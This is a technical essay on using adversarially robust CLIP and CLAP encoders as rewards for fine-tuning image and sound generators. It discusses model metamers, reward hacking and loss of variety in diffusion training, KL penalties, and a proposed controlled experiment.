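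CLAPScore does best at choosing between two sounds in RELATE, partly because Kuan and colleagues included only pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points out of ten. This favours methods such as MR-FlowDPO, which also train on pairs with large differences. CLAP is less useful when the prompt combines several sounds or when the candidates are similar.

CLAP does especially badly with the order of sounds. The test includes captions such as "A dog barks before a car engine starts" and the same events reversed. Kuan and colleagues describe a score of 24% on this test as close to random, and all five versions of CLAP scored below that. Rewarding a generator with CLAP therefore does little to make it put the dog first. A more robust audio encoder wouldn't change this if the two captions have nearly the same text embedding.

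Training on more ratings helps further. In *SPO-CLAPScore*, Takano and Yoshida (2026) trained audio encoders on 7,500 rated pairs for a public competition. They adjusted for some listeners giving more extreme ratings than others, and averaged the predictions of 18 models. The averaged predictions had a rank correlation of 0.614 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.335 for the organisers' baseline. That baseline was a separate score predictor, not plain CLAPScore, so the difference doesn't measure the improvement over CLAP.

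These scorers still compute a cosine between two embeddings, so the formula doesn't limit agreement with listeners. But they were trained on recordings and the output of ordinary generators. They may rank sounds like these well and still have noise-like gradients, because their training didn't include sounds optimised to exploit a scorer's flaws. Conversely, a robust encoder that copies CLAP's embeddings, as FARE copies CLIP's, would keep most of CLAP's disagreements with listeners.

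### Sounds that match a network's responses

The best evidence about robust training for models of hearing comes from *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). A *model metamer* is a synthetic sound or image that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a natural one. If the network ignores the same differences as people, people should recognise the metamer as the same word or object.

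To make an auditory metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one stage while it processed two seconds of speech. They started from very faint white noise and took 24,000 gradient steps to make the noise produce the same activity. They kept only sounds whose activity closely matched the original's and that the network classified as the same word.

The networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a recording. Both architectures tested, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9, begin with a *cochleagram*, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear. Online listeners heard the metamers and typed the word they thought they heard, choosing from 793 possibilities, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same task, people had identified 86% of natural recordings, and the online listeners did about as well.

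Listeners easily recognised metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks, but recognition fell sharply at later stages, where the sounds resembled noise. The networks still identified the words in these sounds as reliably as in the original recordings.

Feather and colleagues then trained the networks adversarially, either by altering the waveform or by altering the cochleagram:

- **Waveform.** In four of five comparisons, people recognised metamers from the adversarially trained network significantly more often than those from the ordinary one. The exception was CochResNet50 with a Euclidean radius of 1.
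- **Cochleagram.** Every comparison with an ordinary network showed a significant improvement. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared above 0.84 in each case. This statistic is the share of variation that an effect explains once other effects are set aside. These metamers were also significantly more recognisable than those from networks trained on altered waveforms.

Many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable even after adversarial training, and recognition didn't improve steadily with robustness. Across 17 auditory networks, robustness and recognition had a correlation of 0.63, but this mostly reflected the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, the two had no obvious relationship. As with image classifiers, the most robust network may therefore not be the best choice.

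Training on random alterations of the same size did not help. Kaur and colleagues trained on far stronger noise, which may explain why their image results seem to conflict with this one. As with images, random noise moves the input very little along any one direction, here only about 0.0025 for a change of length 0.5. The auditory result shows that faint random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training, but it doesn't rule out smoothing.

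### From metamers to reward gradients

None of these experiments used CLAP, a text prompt or a reward, but they relied on the same kind of gradient. Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's activity for a sound $x$, and $a$ the activity to match. Using the squared distance for simplicity,

$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|\phi(x)-a\|^2=J_\phi(x)^\top\big(\phi(x)-a\big).$$

The transposed Jacobian determines what the resulting change sounds like, as it does with CLAP's cosine. If robust training of a speech network makes these changes more recognisable, similar training might do the same for CLAP.

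The gradient steps presumably produced most of the noise that people heard in the auditory experiment, because the starting noise had a standard deviation of only $10^{-7}$. With louder starting noise, the metamers might have shown only what the network is insensitive to, rather than what its gradient adds, since a network insensitive to background noise could leave the starting noise in place.

A more serious difference is that a metamer has to match the activity of an entire stage, which is a much more detailed target than one text embedding. The target also comes from a real recording, so at least one natural sound matches it perfectly. CLAP's text embeddings may have no such match, and maximising the cosine similarity could produce sounds unlike any recording. Recognising a word in clean speech is also a narrower task than matching captions to sirens, rain and music.

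Feather and colleagues also tested whether restricting the search for metamers could replace robust training. For ordinary image networks, a penalty that favoured smooth images made metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. They point out that audio has no obvious equivalent of this penalty. A smooth waveform has little high-frequency sound, so penalising roughness would remove cymbals and consonants such as "s" along with unwanted hiss.

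Their results also support using held-out scorers. How often people recognized a network's metamers correlated strongly with how often other networks did on average, for both images and sounds. Several independent networks could therefore screen for meaningless sounds before people listen to them. But other auditory networks recognized metamers from the ordinary CochResNet50 more often than other image networks recognized metamers from ordinary image networks. Feather and colleagues suggest this is because all their auditory networks share the cochleagram stage. Different versions of CLAP that start from similar spectrograms may also share some weaknesses.

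### Which perturbation radius to use

A perturbation radius for CLAP could limit the change to the waveform, the change to the spectrogram, or how audible the change is. Limiting the change to the waveform is simplest. Feather and colleagues used Euclidean radii of 0.5 and 1 and a maximum change of 0.002 per sample. For two seconds of speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, as in the example above, these changes would be about 32, 26 and at least 34 dB weaker than the speech, respectively. Their audibility would depend on where they fell in time and frequency. The radius of 1 significantly improved CochCNN9 but not CochResNet50, so it isn't clearly too large.

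A limit on the cochleagram has better support, since it gave the most recognisable metamers. If the representation is logarithmic, a fixed limit also permits larger changes in loud passages than in quiet ones. For example, a limit of 1 dB lets the amplitude of each cell rise by about 12%. But neighbouring columns of a spectrogram come from overlapping stretches of sound, so an arbitrary set of changes may not correspond to any real waveform. The encoder could therefore learn to resist changes that no generator can make.

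A psychoacoustic limit would follow hearing more closely. Let $D(t,f)$ be the strength of the alteration $\delta$ at time $t$ and frequency $f$, and $M_x(t,f)$ the greatest energy that the recording $x$ would mask there. The permitted changes are

$$\Delta(x)=\big\{\delta:\ |D(t,f)|^2\le M_x(t,f)\ \text{for all}\ t,f\big\}.$$

One could then adapt FARE's loss and train a new audio encoder $\phi$ to keep the original embedding under any such change:

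$$\min_\phi\ \sum_x\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This is an extension of the work on CLIP, not a tested method for CLAP.

A limit based only on audibility might still be too strict for a reward. It permits almost no change in silent passages, so the encoder would hardly learn to ignore noise there. The logarithm makes the encoder's input most sensitive in those passages, and a generator can fill them with audible hiss. Training would probably have to include some audible changes that don't affect the match with the text. These are hard to define in advance, because a quiet hiss is irrelevant to "a dog barking" but is most of what someone wants from "steam escaping from a distant pipe".

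## Does a robust encoder make a better reward?

CLIPAG's input gradients draw recognisable things and ordinary CLIP's mostly do not, which suggests that a robust encoder should also be the better reward. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The optimiser follows the reward's input gradient.
2. An ordinary encoder's input gradient is mostly adversarial.
3. Robust training makes the gradient semantic.
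4. Following the gradient a long way keeps improving the output.
5. A better match to the text is what people wanted.

The argument from perceptually aligned gradients needs all five of these to be true. If one is false, a robust encoder could still be the better reward for another reason. For example, it might rank finished images more accurately, just as the robust CLIP models more accurately judged which of two images was more similar to a third.

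### Reward hacking without the gradient

Guidance and reward backpropagation follow the input gradient by design. Policy-gradient methods use only the score, and they produce reward hacking too.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The generator made 24 images for each prompt, and training made an image more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. The two rewards were the accuracy of the lettering in the image, as read by a program, and GenEval, which uses an object detector to check things like the number and colour of objects. The table also shows HPSv3, a preference score that training did not use, and a measure of how much the images for a prompt differ.

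| Generator | Lettering | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Trained on lettering | 0.93 | 0.52 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Trained on lettering with GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.60 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Trained on GenEval with GARDO | 0.68 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Plain GRPO raised whichever reward it trained on but lowered HPSv3 and diversity. The images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples along edges. GRPO does not use the reward's gradient, so damage that looks like the effect of an adversarial gradient can appear without one.

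GRPO itself is part of the cause, because it divides each image's advantage over its group by the group's standard deviation. If half the images score 0.801 and the other half 0.799, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Removing the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 in the lettering experiment, still well below the original generator's 9.70. A robust encoder might give similar images more consistent scores, but the division would magnify whatever differences were left.

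GARDO keeps the reward unchanged. It checks whether an image ranks much higher under the training reward than under two other scorers, and pulls the generator back towards an earlier version of itself only for the roughly 10% of images with the largest mismatch. It also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group, so its high diversity figures are partly a result of training for diversity. The HPSv3 results are more convincing, although on GenEval the HPSv3 score still ended below the original generator's.

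The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes similar failures, in which rewards keep rising late in training while artefacts appear and colours become oversaturated. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that preference scores lead to recurring styles and colours, while checkable rewards such as GenEval lead to simplified or missing backgrounds, sometimes very early in training. Combining rewards delayed the problem but did not remove it.

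The first premise can be defended in a weaker form. Under the usual smoothness conditions, backpropagation and policy gradients estimate the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[J_G^\top\nabla_x r(x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,r(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the reward's input gradient, passed back through the whole generator and averaged over its random noise. The right-hand side is the policy gradient. With unlimited samples, both methods would follow the same gradient, so a change to the encoder would affect both. With 24 images per prompt, the policy gradient estimate is probably too noisy to capture a faint pattern that backpropagation would find in one pass. A robust encoder should therefore matter more for backpropagation, though it could still affect the policy gradient.

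A robust encoder could not have prevented the failures in He and colleagues' experiments, though. A reward for legible lettering does not penalize a blurry background, however robust the program that reads the letters is.

### The gradient before and after robust training

An ordinary encoder's gradient is easy to exploit, which is the best evidence that it is mostly adversarial. Changing each pixel value by 2/255 was enough to make ordinary CLIP give noise a higher score than a correctly edited photograph. The off-manifold account explains how an encoder that scores real photographs well can still fail this way.

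A failed shortcut by Clark and colleagues points to the same conclusion about rewards. Their DRaFT-LV method adds fresh noise to several copies of a finished image, removes it, and computes the reward's gradient for each copy. To save time, they tried computing the gradient once, for the original image, and reusing it for the copies. Training was unstable and the generator did not learn effectively. They suggest the gradients at the image and its copies may be too different.

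A gradient that describes a recognisable change, such as floppier ears, should usually still apply after such a small alteration. If the explanation is right, the shortcut should work better with a robust encoder. Checking this would be an easy way to test, without human raters, whether robust training helps in this setting.

However, a gradient can be mostly adversarial and still be useful. Ordinary CLIP improved the colours, shapes and textures of ReNO's images, and it let Direct Ascent Synthesis produce recognisable pictures. In both cases something filtered the gradient before it changed the image. A generator's weights also filter the gradient during fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the filtered gradient is adversarial. The second premise is therefore well supported for raw pixels but uncertain for the changes a generator makes.

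Robust training clearly makes CLIP's gradients easier to recognise, but two papers raise doubts about its other effects. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) added random noise to images from 16 datasets and found that adversarially fine-tuned encoders were much less sensitive to fine variation in the pixels. This is partly good news, because an aligned gradient requires low sensitivity to off-manifold changes, and random noise is nearly all off-manifold. But an encoder that had also stopped responding to fur or small print would produce the same result. The drop in accuracy at identifying car models suggests that robust training does remove some useful detail.

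*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) argues that images altered to lower their cosine similarity with a caption may no longer fool CLIP when similarity is measured in a semantically richer way, so an encoder fine-tuned on them is less robust. Training on attacks against short captions such as "a photo of a dog" may therefore improve the gradient less for a long, detailed prompt. FARE is less exposed to this problem because it uses no captions.

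### Training radius and distance travelled

Robust training protects an encoder against small changes to an image, but fine-tuning a generator can replace a picture's whole background. Published figures for how far a generator's images move during fine-tuning are hard to find, so the distances here are only illustrative.

At CLIP's common input size, an image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning shifts the colours so that a typical value changes by 0.05, or about 13 of 255 levels, the image moves a Euclidean distance of $0.05\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx19.4$. If fine-tuning replaces the background and a typical value changes by 0.2, the distance is 77.6. The table shows these distances divided by the largest alteration used in the encoder's training. For FARE, that alteration is the 4/255 limit from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual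 Metrics*, converted to a Euclidean distance.

| Encoder | Largest alteration in training | Colour shift | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | 1.5 | 13 times | 52 times |
| CLIP-JEM | 3.0 | 6 times | 26 times |
| FARE | 6.1 | 3 times | 13 times |

These ratios look worse than they are because the training radius applies around every training image, not around the generator's first output. As long as the pictures still resemble photographs, they stay close to the kind of image the encoder trained on, even if they have changed completely. Tsipras and colleagues also used a classifier trained at radius 1 to make images that were often convincing at a distance of 40.

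Small errors in a robust encoder's gradient can still add up as the image moves. In the earlier worked example, robust training raised the natural share of the squared gradient from 6% to 87%. The remaining 13% is a share of the squared length, so the unnatural component is 36% as long as the whole gradient. Following this gradient in a straight line for 77.6 would move the image about 28 in unnatural directions, nearly 19 times CLIPAG's training radius. With the ordinary encoder, the figure would be 75. A generator would filter out some of this movement in both cases, and its path would not be straight. The robust encoder is much better in this example, but it only delays the point at which the image leaves the range where the encoder's scores are reliable.

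The fourth premise is therefore plausible for moderate optimisation but doubtful if optimisation is unlimited. Also, an output can be recognisable at a distance of 40 without having improved all the way there.

### Collapse at the highest score

Even if the first four premises hold and the generator's images match the text better and better, they may all become the same image. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that producing a single image is the best solution whenever the expected reward is the only objective.

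Let $p(x)$ be the probability of generating image $x$ for some prompt, and let $x^*$ be the image with the highest reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,r(x)=\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx\ \le\ r(x^*),$$

because an average can't exceed the highest value. If the generator ever produces an image with a lower reward, moving that probability to $x^*$ raises the average. The optimum is to produce $x^*$ every time. Jena and colleagues reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. The size of the differences doesn't matter. If three good pictures score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29, producing them equally often gives an average of 0.293, and producing only the first gives 0.30.

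The proof assumes that the reward is smooth and that some image reaches its highest value. It also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution. No real generator can, but Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse when they trained only small adapters. Finally, the proof assumes that the peak is not flat. If several images tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good, so variety is possible but not rewarded. The result describes the end point of training, and developers can stop earlier.

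Clark and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse by switching off 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor at random, without success. Jena and colleagues explain why no amount of dropout can stop the optimum from being a collapse onto one image. If $u$ is the random choice of units, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_u\,r_u(x)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\tilde r(x),\qquad \tilde r(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\,r_u(x).$$

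The average $\tilde r$ is another fixed reward with its own best image, and so is the reward from a robust encoder.

A robust encoder flattens the peak slightly, because images within a small radius of $x^*$ get nearly the same score. But people can't tell those images apart, so the extra variety doesn't help.

Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not due to deficiencies in existing rewards. This is true of lost variety but not of reward hacking in general, because the proof does not establish whether $x^*$ is a beautiful picture or nonsense, and a better encoder could still improve it. The collapse might not matter to someone who needs a single illustration, but it would to someone who wants nine options to choose from.

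The usual way to keep variety is to penalise the generator for moving away from its starting distribution $p_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, the best distribution is

$$p^*(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

If two images were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.01, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta=0.01$ and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta=0.001$. The right penalty strength is hard to guess in advance. When Jena and colleagues trained on PickScore, Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at a penalty setting of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1.

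They also propose a method that needs no penalty in training. The original generator handles the early sampling steps, which settle the composition, and the fine-tuned one gradually takes over for the details. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the results to those of the fine-tuned generator alone for both diversity and quality.

### Better images with lower scores

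People usually want more from a picture than a match to its caption. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that CLIP-based scores can fall as images improve, because a short prompt doesn't mention most of what a detailed image contains.

They model the score with quantities of information. Let $I(t)$ be the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ the part that image and text share, and $I(v|t)$ everything else in the image. Then

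$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}.$$

For example, if a text has 4 units of information, a plain image that shares 3 of them and adds 1 unit of its own scores $3/\sqrt{4\times4}=0.75$. A richer image that shares 3.5 and adds 5 scores only $3.5/\sqrt{4\times8.5}=0.60$, although it covers more of the text. The formula is a heuristic, since CLIP's training doesn't force the cosine to take this form. But an ideal CLIP could behave similarly, as in the earlier example of a dog in front of a sunset.

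To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand 360,000 prompts and gave these to strong image generators. They compared the results with pairs of older images from which people had already chosen a favourite. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each scorer chose the supposedly better image.

| Scorer | Human favourite over the rejected image | Expanded-prompt image over the human favourite |
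|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Ba and colleagues' combined model | 66.4 | 100 |

CLIP was close to chance on the second comparison. However, Ba and colleagues counted the new images as better because of how they had produced them, and their own model's perfect score is suspicious. People rarely agree so completely about pictures, so the model may have learned to recognise the newer generators' style. On the pairs that people had judged, that model did worse than PickScore. It is credible that CLIP is insensitive to added detail, but these figures probably overstate how often people would disagree with its scores.

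Ba and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by backpropagating a reward from ordinary CLIP, and marked the result as a crash. The aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. An adversarial gradient could have caused this, but so could a bias in CLIP toward sparse images. A robust encoder would fix only the adversarial gradient, and a FARE encoder in particular would inherit any such bias from the original CLIP.

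The two goals can also diverge in the other direction. Jena and colleagues found that generators trained with PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward consistently had lower CLIP scores than the original models. Their pictures became more cartoon-like, even when the prompt asked for a photo.

One response is to stop rewarding the match once it is good enough. When Ba and colleagues prepare training labels for their scorer, they cap CLIP's similarity at a threshold $\theta$:

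$$C(x,t)=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(x,t)}{\theta},\,1\right).$$

A developer could use such a cap in the reward itself. Every image above the threshold would then get the same maximum reward, so the optimum would no longer require collapse, and the gradient would be zero before the optimiser reached extreme scores. Another reward could score appearance. But ordinary CLIP gives some fooling images far higher scores than real pictures, so they would pass any useful threshold. A robust encoder could help here because it would only have to distinguish adequate matches from false ones, which is easier than providing a target to maximise without limit.

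### An experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would fine-tune the same generator twice by reward backpropagation, once with ordinary CLIP as the reward and once with a robust version of the same encoder. Everything else would stay the same, including the prompts, the starting noise and the number of sampling steps that the gradient passes through. FARE would be a good way to make the robust version because it is designed to preserve the original embeddings. With a perturbation radius of zero, it would leave the encoder unchanged, so any difference between the rewards would come from training on perturbed images. Testing several radii would show whether increasing robustness eventually makes the reward worse.

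A fair comparison would match the two generators by how far they have moved from the original, rather than by the number of updates or the penalty. In the test with edited photographs, ordinary CLIP scored correct edits 0.0291 above the unedited versions, while CLIP-JEM scored them 0.0205 above. With $\beta=0.005$, the formula for the best distribution would favour the correct edit by about 340 to 1 under ordinary CLIP and 60 to 1 under CLIP-JEM. With the same penalty, the robust reward would therefore change the generator less and might look safer for that reason alone.

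One suitable distance, which Jena and colleagues use for their penalty, is the average squared difference between the noise predictions of the original and fine-tuned generators over the sampling steps. It doesn't involve CLIP, so it favours neither encoder. To match the distances, researchers could save each generator at many points in training. They could also multiply its adapter weights by a number between 0 and 1, which moves it back towards the original. Clark and colleagues found that this scaling reduced overfitting to HPSv2, as measured by PickScore, more effectively than early stopping or a KL penalty.

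Raters would judge single images for quality and match to the text, without knowing which encoder was used to train the generator. They would also need to see sets of images for the same prompt to notice a loss of variety. Detecting a true preference of 55% with the conventional 80% chance of success would take about 780 independent votes, and more if the same people or prompts recur. Each version would need several training runs, since the result of a single run depends partly on luck.

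A second comparison would separate the effect of an encoder's gradients from the effect of its scores. The original generator would produce 64 images per prompt, and people would compare the images that each encoder scored highest. If they preferred the robust encoder's images by as much here as after fine-tuning, its advantage would probably come from ranking images better, with little contribution from perceptually aligned gradients. The five premises would have strong support if people preferred the robust encoder's images only after fine-tuning, and by a wider margin as the generators moved further from the original.

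Published versions of this experiment are hard to find. The closest work changes something else:

- **A smoothed reward.** *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* compares training on an ordinary reward with training on a flattened one, but the encoder stays ordinary and the human study did not match distances. Its method, RSA-FT, also helped when training combined two or three rewards, although the gains on ImageReward, which was not among them, were only 0.010 to 0.076.
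- **A different meaning of "adversarial".** *The Image as Its Own Reward* found that its DINO reward, which keeps learning during training, worked better than plain DINO similarity. This doesn't show that the reward resists small changes to its input.
- **A robust encoder in another role.** Abad Rocamora and colleagues put robust text encoders inside an image generator, where they interpret the prompt instead of scoring the result. They trained their text and image encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter the text and the image together.
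- **A robust classifier for guidance.** Kawar and colleagues come closest in spirit, but the generator's weights stayed fixed, and the two classifiers in their survey apparently guided it at different strengths.

To use the same design with a music or sound generator, researchers would first have to train a robust version of CLAP. The comparison of 64 candidates would be especially informative there because CLAP's scores agree so weakly with listeners' ratings.
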